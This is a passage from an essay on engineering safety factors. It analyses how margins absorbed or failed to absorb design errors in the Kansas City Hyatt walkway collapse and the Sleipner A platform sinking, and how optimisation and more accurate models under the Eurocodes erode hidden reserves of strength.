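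Hiding the margin might prevent carelessness, since designers can't rely on strength they don't know about. But a later committee may then remove that strength as unnecessary. To keep the margin without tempting designers to rely on it, a committee could state that part of the factor is for undetected mistakes and forbid designers to use that part for mistakes they have found. Under that rule, Cooper would have had to reinforce the bridge or reduce its loads.

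## The Kansas City hotel walkways, 1981: how much error the margin could absorb

The Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City opened with two uncorrected mistakes in its suspended walkways. The safety margin was large enough for either mistake but not for both. On the evening of July 17, 1981, about a year after the opening, two of the walkways fell into the crowded lobby. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) reports 113 deaths, and the Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* reports 114.

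Three walkways crossed the lobby, each with four spans of about 30 feet. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and both fell. The third-floor walkway, which hung separately off to one side and had only the first of the two mistakes, stayed up.

### A nut under a welded seam

Each walkway rested on three steel box beams, and a rod from above held up each end of each beam. The fabricator had made each beam by welding two C-shaped steel channels together, lip to lip, into a hollow box. The rod ran vertically through the welded seams at the top and bottom of the box, and a nut and washer underneath kept the beam from sliding down. The nut pushed up on the thin lips of steel beside the seam instead of on the beam's upright sides. Engineers commonly spread such a concentrated load with a steel plate or stiffeners, but this connection had neither.

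The standard steel manual did not include this kind of connection, and there was no proven method for calculating its strength. Engineers at the Bureau therefore measured its strength by building copies of the beam ends and pulling on the rods until the connection gave way. The weld cracked, the lips folded upward and the nut pulled through. Strength depended mainly on the area of the weld, which accounted for 84 percent of the variation in 28 tests.

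Under the Kansas City building code, each connection in the original design had to carry 20,300 pounds. This was half the weight of a span plus half of a crowd weighing 100 pounds per square foot. The lowest safety factor that the code's steel rules applied to any part of such a connection was 1.67, so the connection should have had a strength of at least 33,900 pounds. The tests indicated about 20,500, or 60 percent of that. The error factor was about 1.65, so

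realised safety factor = 1.67 ÷ 1.65, or about 1.01.

This is the factor for a fully loaded walkway, with about 150 people on every span. The spans were also 8 percent heavier than the drawings implied, which takes the factor just below 1.

### Two rods instead of one

In the original design, a single rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. Early in 1979 the steel fabricator drew two rods instead, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another, four inches further in, from that beam to the second-floor beam. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect stamped the drawings as reviewed. According to the Online Ethics Center, the fabricator and the engineers later disputed what they had told each other about the change.

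Replacing the continuous rod with two rods doubled the load on the nut under the fourth-floor beam. With a continuous rod, that nut would have held up only the fourth-floor beam, because the second-floor beam had its own nut further down the same rod. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hung from the fourth-floor beam, so the upper nut had to hold up both walkways. The load in the upper rod did not change, since it carried both walkways in either design.

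The table gives the Bureau's figures in pounds for one connection. The required strength for the third floor is its design load multiplied by the factor of 1.67.

| Connection | Design load | Required strength | Actual strength | Actual ÷ required | Highest load that evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, second and fourth floors | 20,300 | 33,900 | 20,500 | 60% | 11,500 |
| Fourth floor as built | 40,700 | 68,000 | 18,600 | 27% | 21,400 |
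| Third floor as built | 23,100 | 38,600 | 20,500 | 53% | not estimated |

The connection as built had 27 percent of the required strength. The 31 percent in the Bureau's summary is the load that evening as a share of the required strength. The combined error factor was about 3.65, the product of 1.65 for the weak original design, 2.0 for the doubled load, and 1.1 because a beam end with two rods was about 9 percent weaker than one with a single rod.

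By these estimates, the walkways could barely support their own weight. With the walkways empty, the most heavily loaded connection carried 18,900 pounds, but its estimated strength was 18,200. The real connections were probably a little stronger, because the hotel's channels had slightly thicker sides than the copies, and three tests on salvaged pieces gave fairly high results. The walkways stood for nearly two years after workers poured their concrete decks. SGH, an engineering firm that the construction manager's insurer hired to find the cause, also found two errors and concluded that the walkways had been on the verge of collapse since construction.

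### Either mistake alone

The original design would have survived the evening. Television footage from a few minutes before the collapse showed roughly 40 people on the second-floor walkway, and from this the Bureau estimated that the two walkways held at most 63 people in total. Their weight was about a twentieth of the crowd load that the code required designers to assume. With continuous rods, no connection would have carried more than 11,500 pounds, so the realised safety factor would have been 20,500 ÷ 11,500, or about 1.8. Some witnesses remembered as many as 100 people on the second-floor walkway, but even that crowd would probably have been safe. A connection would have failed only with about 140 people on each of the neighbouring spans, or about 90 if they all stood at the same railing.

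Most of this protection came from the code's cautious assumption about crowds. The design load was 1.77 times the real load that evening, and the stated safety factor of 1.67 does not include this reserve. The full calculation is 1.67 × 1.77 ÷ 1.65, or about 1.79. The mistake cancelled almost the entire safety factor, so the walkway would have stood because it was carrying far fewer people than the code assumed.

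If the designers had got the connection right and only the rods had changed, the connection could have held about 30,800 pounds, which is the required 33,900 less 9 percent for the second rod. The load that evening was 21,400 pounds, so the factor would have been about 1.4 and the walkways would not have fallen on the dancers in the lobby. The connection would still have violated the code badly, with a factor of about 0.76 under the full design load.

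With both mistakes, the safety factor that evening was 18,600 ÷ 21,400, or about 0.87. Ordinary variability contributed little to the collapse. The steel met its specification, and the Bureau found that neither materials nor workmanship had played a significant role. The other connections could not take over the load when one failed, because all six had the same two flaws and almost no spare strength.

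A moderately larger safety factor might have postponed the collapse. If the code had required a factor of 2.0, and the designers had strengthened the connection in proportion, the connection would have held about 22,300 pounds. That would have been enough for the crowd on July 17, but a crowd about a third larger would have brought the walkways down. The connection would have needed a factor of about 3.65 to carry the full design load despite both mistakes.

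This calculation assumes that the designers miscalculated the connection's strength. If they never calculated it, a higher safety factor in the code would have changed nothing, because the factor only affects parts that someone sizes with it. The mayor's office tried to obtain the original design calculations on the Bureau's behalf but failed. The report concludes from the lack of stiffeners or plates that the concentrated load had not received proper attention, which is consistent with either a wrong calculation or none.

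### Mistakes that a collapse next door revealed

The third-floor walkway shows the effect of the first mistake alone. It was wider and heavier than the others, so its connections had only 53 percent of the required strength, but it carried guests for a year and did not fall on the evening of the collapse. Investigators later found bent steel at several of its beam ends and what looked like small cracks in two places. According to *Construction Concerns*, an article from the insurance broker RT Specialty, workers removed the walkway because it was too dangerous to leave in place.

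Some of this damage probably dated from before the collapse. In laboratory tests, most of which used two rods, welds began to crack at 5,000 to 8,000 pounds, and the sides of the beam visibly bent at 10,000 to 12,000 pounds. Each third-floor connection carried about 9,500 pounds from the walkway's own weight. A close look at the beam ends might therefore have revealed the mistake, but two layers of gypsum board covered the steel for fire protection.

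The investigation also found that the rods were undersized. Under the code, each rod could carry 21,300 pounds, but the design load on the upper rods was 40,700 pounds, with or without the change. That is an error factor of 1.9, larger than the one for the original connection. The rods stayed intact because the highest load that evening was 21,400 pounds, almost exactly what the code allowed. If the connections had been sound, probably nobody would have rechecked the rods.

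There were a few chances to find the mistakes earlier. An inspection report from August 1979 noted that the hanging walkways were inaccessible. In October the architect's log mentioned that fitters were refusing to work on the fourth-floor walkway because of a comment by a team inspecting the lobby's connections. The entry, as the Bureau quotes it, does not include the comment.

### The missing record

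A margin that absorbs a mistake prevents the failure that would most obviously reveal it. The designers then have no reason to correct the detail and may use it again, without knowing how much margin they have left. Anyone who assumed in 1979 that the original connection met the code would have overestimated its strength by about 65 percent, just when the new rods doubled its load.

The same effect distorts the evidence about safety factors, because investigators mostly study structures that fell. In the earlier example with a ratio of 2.5, nearly every design with an error factor of 5 fails, but only about 1 in 400 with an error factor of 1.3 does. If the two mistakes were equally common, investigators would see about 400 collapses from the large one for every collapse from the small one. They could easily conclude that real mistakes are too big for any reasonable margin, even if margins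 had absorbed half of them.

But the missing record doesn't show that margins absorb many mistakes. A standing building with an absorbed mistake looks the same from the outside as one with no mistake. The Kansas City hotel adds a few confirmed examples, in the third-floor connections and the rods, but they all come from one project that investigators examined because part of it had collapsed. We can't infer from them how common such mistakes are elsewhere.

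A better estimate would require engineers to recheck a random sample of standing buildings, including the connections behind the walls. Access would probably be hard to get. In Kansas City, even with 113 people dead and a request from the mayor, the Bureau never obtained the design calculations, and it needed court orders to weigh the wreckage and take samples. Owners of buildings with no visible problem would have less reason to cooperate.

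## The Sleipner A platform, 1991: a computer analysis that understated the shear

On August 23, 1991, the concrete base of a Norwegian gas platform, Sleipner A, sank in a fjord near Stavanger. Boats rescued everyone aboard, but the loss cost about $700 million. Sleipner's designers had software that checked several thousand places in the base under several hundred combinations of loads, whereas the designers of the Kansas City walkways may never have calculated the strength of the connection that failed.

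### A hollow base that had to float

Norwegian Contractors built the base for the state oil company Statoil. Sleipner A was the contractor's twelfth Condeep, a type of platform that stands on the seabed on a cluster of hollow concrete cells. The base was 110 metres high and had 24 cells, four of which continued upward as shafts to support the deck. The straight walls between the cells met around small triangular gaps called tricells. The 32 tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater once the cells were submerged, so a wall between a tricell and a dry shaft had to hold back the full pressure of the sea.

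The water pressure on the base is highest before the platform leaves the fjord, when the deck is fitted and the base is about 20 metres deeper than it will be in service. The builders let water into the cells until the base is nearly submerged, float the deck over it, and pump the water out so that the base rises and lifts the deck. On August 23 they were lowering the base in preparation for this, to find small leaks, test the equipment and train the crew (Barry, 2013, *The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform*). When the base was about 5 metres above the planned depth, a wall cracked, and water entered a shaft faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank in about 18 minutes.

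Designers of such a base can't just make the walls thicker, because the base might not float or might be unstable under tow. They therefore use rather low safety factors and depend on careful design, as Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*. Collins and colleagues judge the failed wall against a factor of 1.5. According to *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), a study based on internal reports and interviews with the engineers, the rules also allowed reduced factors if designers assumed the least favourable dimensions within the tolerances.

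### How the analysis understated the shear

A finite-element program divides its model of the structure into small pieces, called elements, and calculates the forces and stresses at only a few points in each. Engineers estimate the values elsewhere from these points, so the result depends on the number and shape of the elements.

The shear force in a wall tends to make one part of it slide past the next. In a tricell wall under water pressure, the shear is zero in the middle and rises linearly towards each end. Each end carries half the load, so the shear there is easy to calculate by hand. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a re-analysis written as an exercise for engineers, uses a simplified wall with a span of 5 metres. At a depth of 65 metres, the water pressure is about 65 tonnes per square metre. A strip of this wall one metre high then carries 325 tonnes, about 163 at each end.

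Sleipner's designers relied on the computer for the shear force. Their program, NASTRAN, gave one stress result for each element in the tricell wall, and they had to extend these results to the end of the wall, where the shear is greatest. The elements were large because the designers modelled the complete structure with limited computing power, and many were skewed to fit the tricell's corners. According to Barry, the designers extended the results by fitting a parabola to them, although the shear follows a straight line.

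A coarse mesh could still have given the right answer. With rectangular elements, NAFEMS found an average shear stress of 2.27 units halfway between the middle of the wall and its end. Extrapolating in a straight line from zero at the middle gives 4.55 at the end, which agrees exactly with the hand calculation. With skewed elements similar to Sleipner's, the shear was about 48 percent too low at the point where the program calculated it. Using that same value for the end of the wall would have understated the shear there by 62 percent.

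Published figures for the actual understatement differ slightly. Wackers gives 43 percent, NAFEMS and Barry give about 45 percent, and other accounts give 47 percent. All are percentages of the correct force. SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil's investigation, recalculated that force with other software. If the analysis understated the force by 45 percent, it would have shown about 90 tonnes at the end of the simplified wall instead of 163. The error factor is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. The other two percentages give factors of 1.75 and 1.9.

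### A short bar and an optimistic formula

The wall also had too little steel where it failed. Steel bars about a metre long, with plates welded to their ends (T-headed bars), ran across the joint in each corner of the tricell. The lower part of the wall had stirrups to resist shear, but these stopped just below the break.

Collins and Vecchio of the University of Toronto analysed the wall with software that models how reinforced concrete behaves as it fails. Their first run predicted failure under 62 metres of water, and the wall actually failed at an estimated 65 metres. They already knew how the platform had failed, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. But Norwegian Contractors commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the engineers' explanation, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). In further runs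 of the software, the wall could withstand about 20 metres more water if the stirrups continued higher up or if the T-headed bars were half a metre longer.

The designers left out the stirrups partly because the computer analysis understated the shear. They also overestimated the wall's strength. Compression along a wall helps concrete resist shear, and the Norwegian concrete code of 1977 overstated this effect. Collins and colleagues found that the code's method predicted failure at 120 metres, 1.85 times the depth at which the wall broke. The error factor from this accepted method was about as large as the one from the computer analysis.

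Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, the engineering firm that had detailed the steel, hired Collins and Vecchio and stood to benefit from a finding against the code. The comparison between 120 and 65 metres is still hard to dismiss. Ivar Holand of SINTEF (1997) also attributes the loss to two simultaneous errors, but names the arrangement of the reinforcement as the second.

### Either mistake could hide the weak wall

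To fit the deck, the builders needed the wall to withstand 70 metres of water. The table compares its actual strength with what the designers would have calculated with one or both mistakes. The rows with the understated shear are rough estimates that assume an understatement of 45 percent and a strength proportional to the shear.

| Case | Depth of water at failure (metres) | Safety factor (depth ÷ 70) |
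|---|---|---|
| Calculated with both mistakes | about 220 | 3.1 |
| Calculated with the correct shear and the code's strength | 120 | 1.7 |
| Calculated with the understated shear and the true strength | about 120 | 1.7 |
| Needed for a factor of 1.5 | 105 | 1.5 |
| Predicted with longer bars or more stirrups | about 85 | 1.2 |
| Actual wall | 65 | 0.93 |

Either mistake alone would have made the Sleipner wall look acceptable, since the calculation gives more than the required 105 metres with only one of them, whereas in Kansas City the margin could absorb either mistake alone. A hand calculation, which NAFEMS argues would have been sufficient for this wall, would have given the correct shear force. But an engineer who compared that force with the strength given by the code would still have passed the wall.

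With both mistakes, the designers would have thought the wall had about twice the required strength. Its actual safety factor was 3.1 ÷ 1.8 ÷ 1.85, or about 0.93. A higher safety factor in the code would have done little for this wall, because even a required factor of 3 would not have called for stirrups when the wall appeared to have 3.1. A higher factor might have helped indirectly, if other loads had forced the designers to thicken the same wall. This supports the view of NASA's engineers that a factor can't make up for a wrong analysis, though here the reason is that the analysis also determined where the factor applied.

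A required minimum amount of steel would have been more useful. Engineers at Olav Olsen told Wackers about a proposal to put some reinforcement at every level of the structure, whatever the computer showed, but the designers rejected it. Wackers explains that the steel would have added cost and weight, the walls had little room for it, and confidence in the software made it seem unnecessary. If the minimum had included stirrups like those lower down, the wall would have withstood about 85 metres of water, enough for fitting the deck.

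The mistakes also nearly went undetected. With 8 percent more strength, the wall would have withstood the planned 70 metres. In service the base would have stood about 20 metres higher in the water, and if the pressure on the wall had fallen accordingly, the actual safety factor would have been 65 ÷ 50, or 1.3. The platform might then have operated for decades with a wall less than half as strong as everyone believed.

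### Why the earlier platforms survived

Norwegian Contractors had never lost a platform before. Wackers describes several ways Sleipner differed from earlier platforms. Most of these differences left it with less protection against a weak tricell.

In the 1970s, tricell corners cracked during the construction of an earlier Condeep, Statfjord A. For later platforms the engineers changed the shape of the tricells and placed steel bars, bent like bicycle handlebars, across the corners to stop cracks from spreading. The Gullfaks platforms of the 1980s also had closed tricells, with pipes that let the crew control the water pressure inside. At Sleipner the designers left a hole, eventually 50 centimetres wide, in the top of each tricell, which made the pipes and valves unnecessary. The walls then had to take the full water pressure, and once one cracked, the crew could not shut off the water.

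The first drawings for Sleipner still showed the handlebar bars. Norwegian Contractors had T-headed bars left in stock and asked to use them instead. Olav Olsen checked them and agreed. The company had used some 80,000 of these bars on the largest Gullfaks platform, so the type was familiar.

Sleipner was also the first Condeep for which Norwegian Contractors took responsibility for the global analysis. Outside specialists had done it before, with different software. The designers found that the tricell walls were too long for their reduced thickness, so they filled in the sharp corners. This shortened the walls but left four elements across each wall in the computer model instead of six. One of the company's senior engineers later said that six was the best number.

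These accounts contain no calculation of how much protection each difference removed, so it is uncertain which of them would have saved Sleipner if reversed. The Condeeps designed after 1977 may have depended on the same optimistic strength formula. If so, their closed tricells, thicker walls and bent bars could have compensated for the formula's error.

### Confidence in precise numbers

The designers specified the curved outer walls of the cells as 490 millimetres thick instead of 500, which Collins and colleagues regard as a sign of how precise the designers thought their work was. This was a 2 percent reduction, but the same analysis underestimated the shear in the tricell walls by nearly half. Wackers describes the engineers' pride in using no more concrete or steel than necessary. They trusted their software to be accurate and saw little reason for thicker walls. Trimming material in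 this way is risky when some of the apparent surplus strength comes from an error in the model.

The engineers also relied on the software to identify the critical locations to check by hand. The two mistakes made the ends of the tricell walls look safe, so the software did not list them. A list of the places where failure would be most serious would have been a better guide, because it would not have depended on the results being checked.

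Veritec, the outside firm that reviewed parts of the design, expressed concern about long, narrow elements, and two consultants then examined all the irregular ones. They proposed corrections in several places, including the domes of the cells, but the team left the tricells unchanged. The elements there were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees from a right angle, and according to the handbook the team used, results were generally good up to 45 degrees. The reviewers checked whether the elements had acceptable shapes, but nobody seems to have compared the calculated shear with half the water load on the wall.

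Commentators disagree about whether the understated shear counts as a gross error. A Norwegian professor told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong. Wackers concludes that there was "NO ERROR", because the engineers broke no definite rule, their choices passed several reviews, and the mistake became obvious only after the platform had sunk. His argument is persuasive for the skewed elements, which were within the handbook's limits. But calculating the force at the end of a uniformly loaded wall is elementary mechanics, and an analysis that gets it wrong by a factor of 1.8 is mistaken even if every step followed the handbook. Wackers's argument applies better to the code's strength formula, which the designers had no obvious reason to doubt.

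### The second base

Statoil had contracts to deliver gas from October 1993, and Collins and colleagues estimated the lost production at perhaps $1 million a day. Finding and correcting all the flaws in the software would have taken too long, so the engineers designed the replacement with the hand methods they had used for the first Condeeps about twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results were available, they had finished the design and built most of the structure. Wackers describes a different order, in which engineers used hand calculations to check the computer's results, but in both accounts they compared the two.

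The new base had thicker walls, better details in the tricell corners and a large amount of shear reinforcement. The builders ran full-scale tests before exposing the structure to each new stage of loading. According to Barry, the tests showed 70 percent more capacity than the original tricells had. If the depth of water the walls could withstand increased by the same proportion, the new limit was about 110 metres, a safety factor of about 1.6. The builders joined the new base to its deck on April 29, 1993.

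Engineers put more effort into checking the computer analysis of later platforms. Waagaard (1993), in *Non-Linear Finite Element Analysis in Offshore Concrete Structural Engineering Computing*, reports that engineers examined structural details with methods that account for the material's non-linear behaviour. Holand recommended better coordination between preliminary design and the global analysis, more teaching of basic mechanics, and software that warns users of possible errors.

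## The Eurocodes today: what optimisation and better models take away

The loss of Sleipner A gave engineers good reason to want more accurate models. These models can also lead to weaker structures, because the cruder models they replace are often cautious and so leave a hidden reserve of strength. Optimisation software removes more of this reserve by searching for the lightest design that passes every check.

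### Replacing a cautious model

The partial factors in the Eurocodes work together with standard models for wind, traffic and the strength of members. Teichgräber studies what happens if an engineer replaces a standard model with a better one but keeps the same factors. The better model is more precise, so fewer structures turn out much weaker than intended. But it lacks the cautious bias of the standard model, so structures are weaker on average. The failure probability can go up or down, depending on which effect is larger.

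His first case study concerns wind. The Eurocode calculates the wind load by multiplying the wind pressure at the site by three coefficients, one for the terrain, one for the structure's shape, and one for its size and vibration. The better model takes these four values from long wind records at the site and from wind-tunnel tests.

Teichgräber follows the wind engineer Alan Davenport in assuming that the true values average 0.8 times the Eurocode's for pressure and terrain each, 0.9 times for shape, and 1.0 times for size and vibration. Multiplying these ratios gives a true wind load of about 58 percent of the Eurocode's. Records from 265 German weather stations give an average ratio of 0.82 for pressure, which supports the assumed 0.8.

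Teichgräber compares the two models on designs in steel, concrete, timber and masonry with different mixes of wind and permanent load. In the table, "size" means the required size of a member, such as its cross-sectional area. Sizes and failure probabilities are relative to the Eurocode design.

| Part of the wind model replaced | Size | Yearly failure probability | Extra factor needed on wind load | Size with extra factor |
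|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Terrain | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Shape | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Size and vibration | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

The rows for pressure and terrain show both effects. The Eurocode overstates both values by the same amount on average. For wind pressure, the site records reduce the scatter of the Eurocode's error from 30 percent to 10, and this gain in precision almost makes up for the lost caution. For terrain, the better model reduces the scatter only from 15 percent to 5, which is too small a gain to make up for the lost caution, so the failure probability triples.

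With all four parts replaced, members are 38 percent smaller and fail about four times as often. Teichgräber's correction multiplies the wind load by a further 1.20. This restores the Eurocode's average failure probability of about 3 in 100,000 a year, and members are still 30 percent smaller. He suggests that code writers or the developers of a new model calculate such a correction once, so that every engineer who uses the model can apply it.

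The 1.20 is less certain than it looks, because terrain has the largest individual correction and Teichgräber found no data to check Davenport's figure for it. The savings may also be smaller in practice, because the study considers only strength. Limits on how far a floor or frame may bend often determine a member's size, and a better wind model does not remove the extra strength that results from those limits.

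### Bridges designed for simulated traffic

The second case study compares the Eurocode's standard traffic load with a simulation. Teichgräber designed 27 versions of a two-lane concrete motorway bridge, with one to three spans of 15, 20 or 25 metres and light, medium or heavy traffic. Working with concrete specialists at his university, he used measurements from two German motorways to simulate 100 years of traffic and recorded the forces in each bridge every second.

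The bridges designed for the simulated traffic needed 29 percent less reinforcing steel on average. The saving depended on both the bridge and the traffic. For a single 15-metre span, the main reinforcement fell from 113 to 79 square centimetres under light traffic, but only to 108 under heavy traffic. For a single 25-metre span, it fell from 265 to 201 under light traffic and to 216 under heavy traffic, so the standard load gave this bridge a considerable reserve even under heavy traffic.

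The failure probability of the whole bridge rose by a factor of several million, from between 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁴ to between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁷. Even the highest value is only 1 in 10 million, so nobody would need to worry about either design if the numbers were complete. At probabilities this small, ordinary scatter will almost never bring down these bridges, so any real failure would probably have another cause.

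Teichgräber then used a simpler model to study existing bridges whose traffic has become 30 percent heavier since they were built. The average yearly failure probability rises from 5 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. If an engineer had underestimated the traffic by the same amount, the error factor would have been 1.3, and the reserve would have protected the bridge in the same way.

When he reassessed these bridges with simulated traffic, 69 percent passed. Those that passed had an average failure probability of about 2 in 100 million, lower than the original designs had under the original traffic. Accurate models are therefore safer for assessing old bridges than for designing new ones. An old bridge already has the extra steel, and the model only helps to separate strong bridges from weak ones.

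New bridges designed with the simulation had an average failure probability of 3 in 10 million, about six times that of the standard designs in the same model. Teichgräber concludes that the simulation-based designs would need an additional safety factor, but he does not calculate one.

Even an accurate model describes the structure on the drawings, which may differ from the one on site. According to an article in the American Society of Civil Engineers' Civil Engineering Source, everything in a computer model is square and fits within a sixteenth of an inch. The article contrasts this with the Boston molasses tank that burst in 1919 and killed 21 people. The owner had specified a safety factor of 3, but the fabricator used thinner steel plates, and investigators put the actual factor at about 1.8. A more accurate calculation from the drawings would not have revealed this error, which was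 a factor of about 1.7.

### When every member is at its limit

Engineers usually choose members from a list of standard sizes and repeat the same size in many places, so most members are stronger than the code requires. An optimiser trims the members until as many as possible only just meet its requirements.

Suppose a structure has ten members and collapses if any one of them fails. The code requires a ratio of mean strength to mean load of 2.5, as in the earlier examples. In the ordinary design, one member just meets this requirement and the other nine carry two-thirds of their permitted load, so their ratio is 3.75. An optimiser trims those nine until their ratio is also 2.5.

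Suppose a mistake with an error factor of 2 affects one member at random. In the optimised structure, that member has a failure probability of about 17 percent, whichever member it is. In the ordinary structure, the mistake has a 90 percent chance of affecting a member with spare strength, whose failure probability is about 0.4 percent. The average across the ordinary structure is about 2 percent, so optimisation has made this mistake roughly eight times as likely to make the affected member fail.

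The optimised structure is also less safe when no one has made a mistake. If the members fail independently, its notional failure probability is about ten times as high, because ten members are at the limit instead of one. Engineers using the Eurocodes normally check members one at a time, and each of the ten still passes.

Spare strength in neighbouring members can even cover mistakes that a safety factor on the affected member cannot. In the first section, a thicker rope was no help against an unfastened hook. Suppose instead that four hangers share a load equally, each at two-thirds of its permitted load, and a worker leaves one unfastened. The other three each carry a third more, or 89 percent of the permitted load. If an optimiser had trimmed the hangers so that each carried its full permitted load, the remaining three would carry 133 percent of it, and their ratio of strength to load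 would fall from 2.5 to about 1.9.

Teichgräber proposes to take this kind of reserve into account too. He would add a partial factor that allows weaker members where others can take over their load, and requires stronger ones where a single failure would bring down the whole structure. This would make reliability more even and save material, but in structures with alternative load paths it would use up part of the reserve that helps after a mistake. He expects the potential to be small in most cases and thinks checking members one at a time is mostly satisfactory.

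### Choosing the design that the model overrates

Optimisation also makes errors in the model more harmful. Suppose a structure must carry a load of 100 with a safety factor of 1.5, so its calculated strength must be at least 150. An engineer has five candidate designs. The model's strength estimates are right on average, but too high for some designs and too low for others.

| Design | Weight | True strength | Model error | Calculated strength | Passes? |
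|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 160 | −10% | 144 | No |
| B | 95 | 152 | 0 | 152 | Yes |
| C | 90 | 144 | +5% | 151 | Yes |
| D | 85 | 136 | +12% | 152 | Yes |
| E | 80 | 128 | −7% | 119 | No |

The optimiser chooses D, the lightest design that passes. D passes only because the model overestimates its true safety factor of 1.36 by 12 percent. A, the strongest design, does not pass under the same model. The five errors average zero, but the error in the chosen design tends to be an overestimate, because a light design is more likely to pass if the model overestimates its safety factor. Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse.

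The effect grows with the number of candidates, and software can compare thousands of designs where an engineer working by hand might compare five. Suppose that all candidates have the same true strength, that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and that the optimiser picks the design with the highest calculated strength. On average, the model then overestimates the chosen design's strength by about 12 percent if there are 5 candidates, 25 percent if there are 100 and 32 percent if there are 1,000.

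These percentages are upper estimates for most real projects. Candidate designs usually resemble one another, so the model's errors are similar for all of them, and choosing among them has a smaller effect, though in the same direction. Committees presumably base the scatter they assume for model error on tests of ordinary members that were not picked for their high calculated strength. An optimised design may therefore have a larger model error than its partial factors allow for. Checking the chosen design with a second model helps if that model has different errors.

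### The warning from buckling theory

Engineers who study buckling have known for decades that an optimal design can be dangerous. Warner Koiter's 1945 Delft dissertation showed that tiny imperfections in shape can greatly reduce the load at which some structures buckle. In the most sensitive cases, the loss of strength grows with the square root of the imperfection, so an imperfection one-hundredth as large still causes one-tenth of the loss. Thin cylinders compressed from end to end are a well-known example. In tests they have often buckled at less than half the load calculated for a perfect cylinder.

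J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt connected this with optimisation in a 1974 paper, *Dangers of structural optimization*. A structure can often buckle in more than one way, for example by bowing along its whole length or by wrinkling in one of its thin plates. If one kind of buckling needs a much higher load than the other, an optimiser will move material from where it resists the first to where it resists the second, until both happen at the same load. This is the best design for a perfect structure, but in a real one the two kinds of buckling can reinforce each other, and small imperfections then reduce its strength much more.

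An ordinary steel column shows a similar effect and is easier to calculate. It can fail because the steel yields or because the column buckles. A standard formula for a slightly bowed column gives the average stress f at which its most stressed edge yields:

(Y − f) × (B − f) = η × f × B.

Y is the yield stress of the steel and B is the buckling stress of a perfectly straight column. η measures the initial bow and is the ratio of the bending stress the bow causes under a small load to the direct stress. The table gives the strength lost to the bow, compared with a straight column that yields at Y.

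| Initial bow | B is four times Y | B equals Y |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.01 | 1.3% | 9.5% |
| η = 0.1 | 11% | 27% |

If yielding and buckling happen at the same stress, even the very small bow removes almost a tenth of the strength. An engineer who assumes perfectly straight columns would see no benefit in keeping B above Y. Modern codes allow for ordinary bows in columns, so a designer who follows them avoids this mistake. The danger remains for new shapes and ways of failing that the codes don't allow for.

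### The case for using less material

Unneeded material adds to resource use and carbon emissions. According to Teichgräber, construction in the European Union uses 1.2 to 1.4 billion tonnes of material a year, about 3 tonnes per inhabitant. Making steel and cement releases large amounts of carbon dioxide, and governments have started to limit these emissions. Denmark, for example, has capped the life-cycle emissions of large new buildings since 2023.

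In *Utilization of structural steel in buildings* (2014), Moynihan and Allwood examined more than 10,000 beams in 23 British building designs and found that the beams used less than half of their capacity on average. The main reason was rationalisation, the practice of using the same beam in many places because extra steel costs less than extra labour. Cyrille Dunant and colleagues at Cambridge later studied real steel frames and found that roughly a third or more of the steel was not structurally necessary.

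A beam that uses half its capacity has a hidden reserve of 2, on top of the safety factor in the code. It could have a mistake with an error factor of 2 and still meet the code. But rationalisation gives the most reserve to the lightly loaded beams in each group and the least to the most heavily loaded one, because the engineer sizes the whole group to suit that beam. There is no reason to think mistakes happen mainly in lightly loaded beams, and larger beams don't strengthen the connections, which is where the Kansas City walkways failed. Rationalisation may also prevent some mistakes, because workers are less likely to mix up beams if most of them are identical.

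Cautious load models distribute reserve just as unevenly. On Teichgräber's assumptions, the Eurocode overstates the wind load considerably on average but understates it for about 6 percent of structures, which therefore get no reserve from the wind model. An accurate model would make these structures stronger and the others lighter, which is a good argument for using one.

*Deterministic Structural Design* (2026), an article from Tampere University in Finland, criticises partial factors for the same reason. Committees calibrate the factors to meet the target on average, so roughly as many designs fall short of it as exceed it. The article also argues that using one material factor for every kind of load makes some members up to about 20 percent stronger than necessary. It proposes a separate material factor for each kind of load, so that every design meets the target exactly.

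The proposal depends on the author's claim that independently varying loads should be added in full, without the usual reduction for the low chance that they peak together. This contradicts standard probability theory, as the author acknowledges. The criticism of averages is sound even without that claim. But more uniform reliability can also reduce protection against mistakes, as the earlier comparison of dead and live loads showed.

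### Adjustable factors in the new concrete code

The second generation of the Eurocodes lets engineers use lower factors under certain conditions. The concrete code, EN 1992-1-1:2023, normally requires partial factors of 1.15 for reinforcing steel, 1.5 for concrete, and 1.4 for the shear strength of members without shear reinforcement. Its Annex A allows lower values if the engineer knows more than usual about the materials, the dimensions or the accuracy of the calculation, and if the producers of the steel and concrete follow strict quality control. The previous version allowed some reductions for better quality control and measured dimensions. The new one covers more situations, including existing structures and precast concrete.

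Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete Structures*, explain and test the method. The adjusted factor is

partial factor = e^(0.8 × 3.8 × V) ÷ bias.

The 3.8 is the target reliability index over fifty years, and 0.8 is the sensitivity factor for strength. V is the combined scatter of the strength. The bias is the average true strength divided by the strength the engineer calculates with the code's nominal values.

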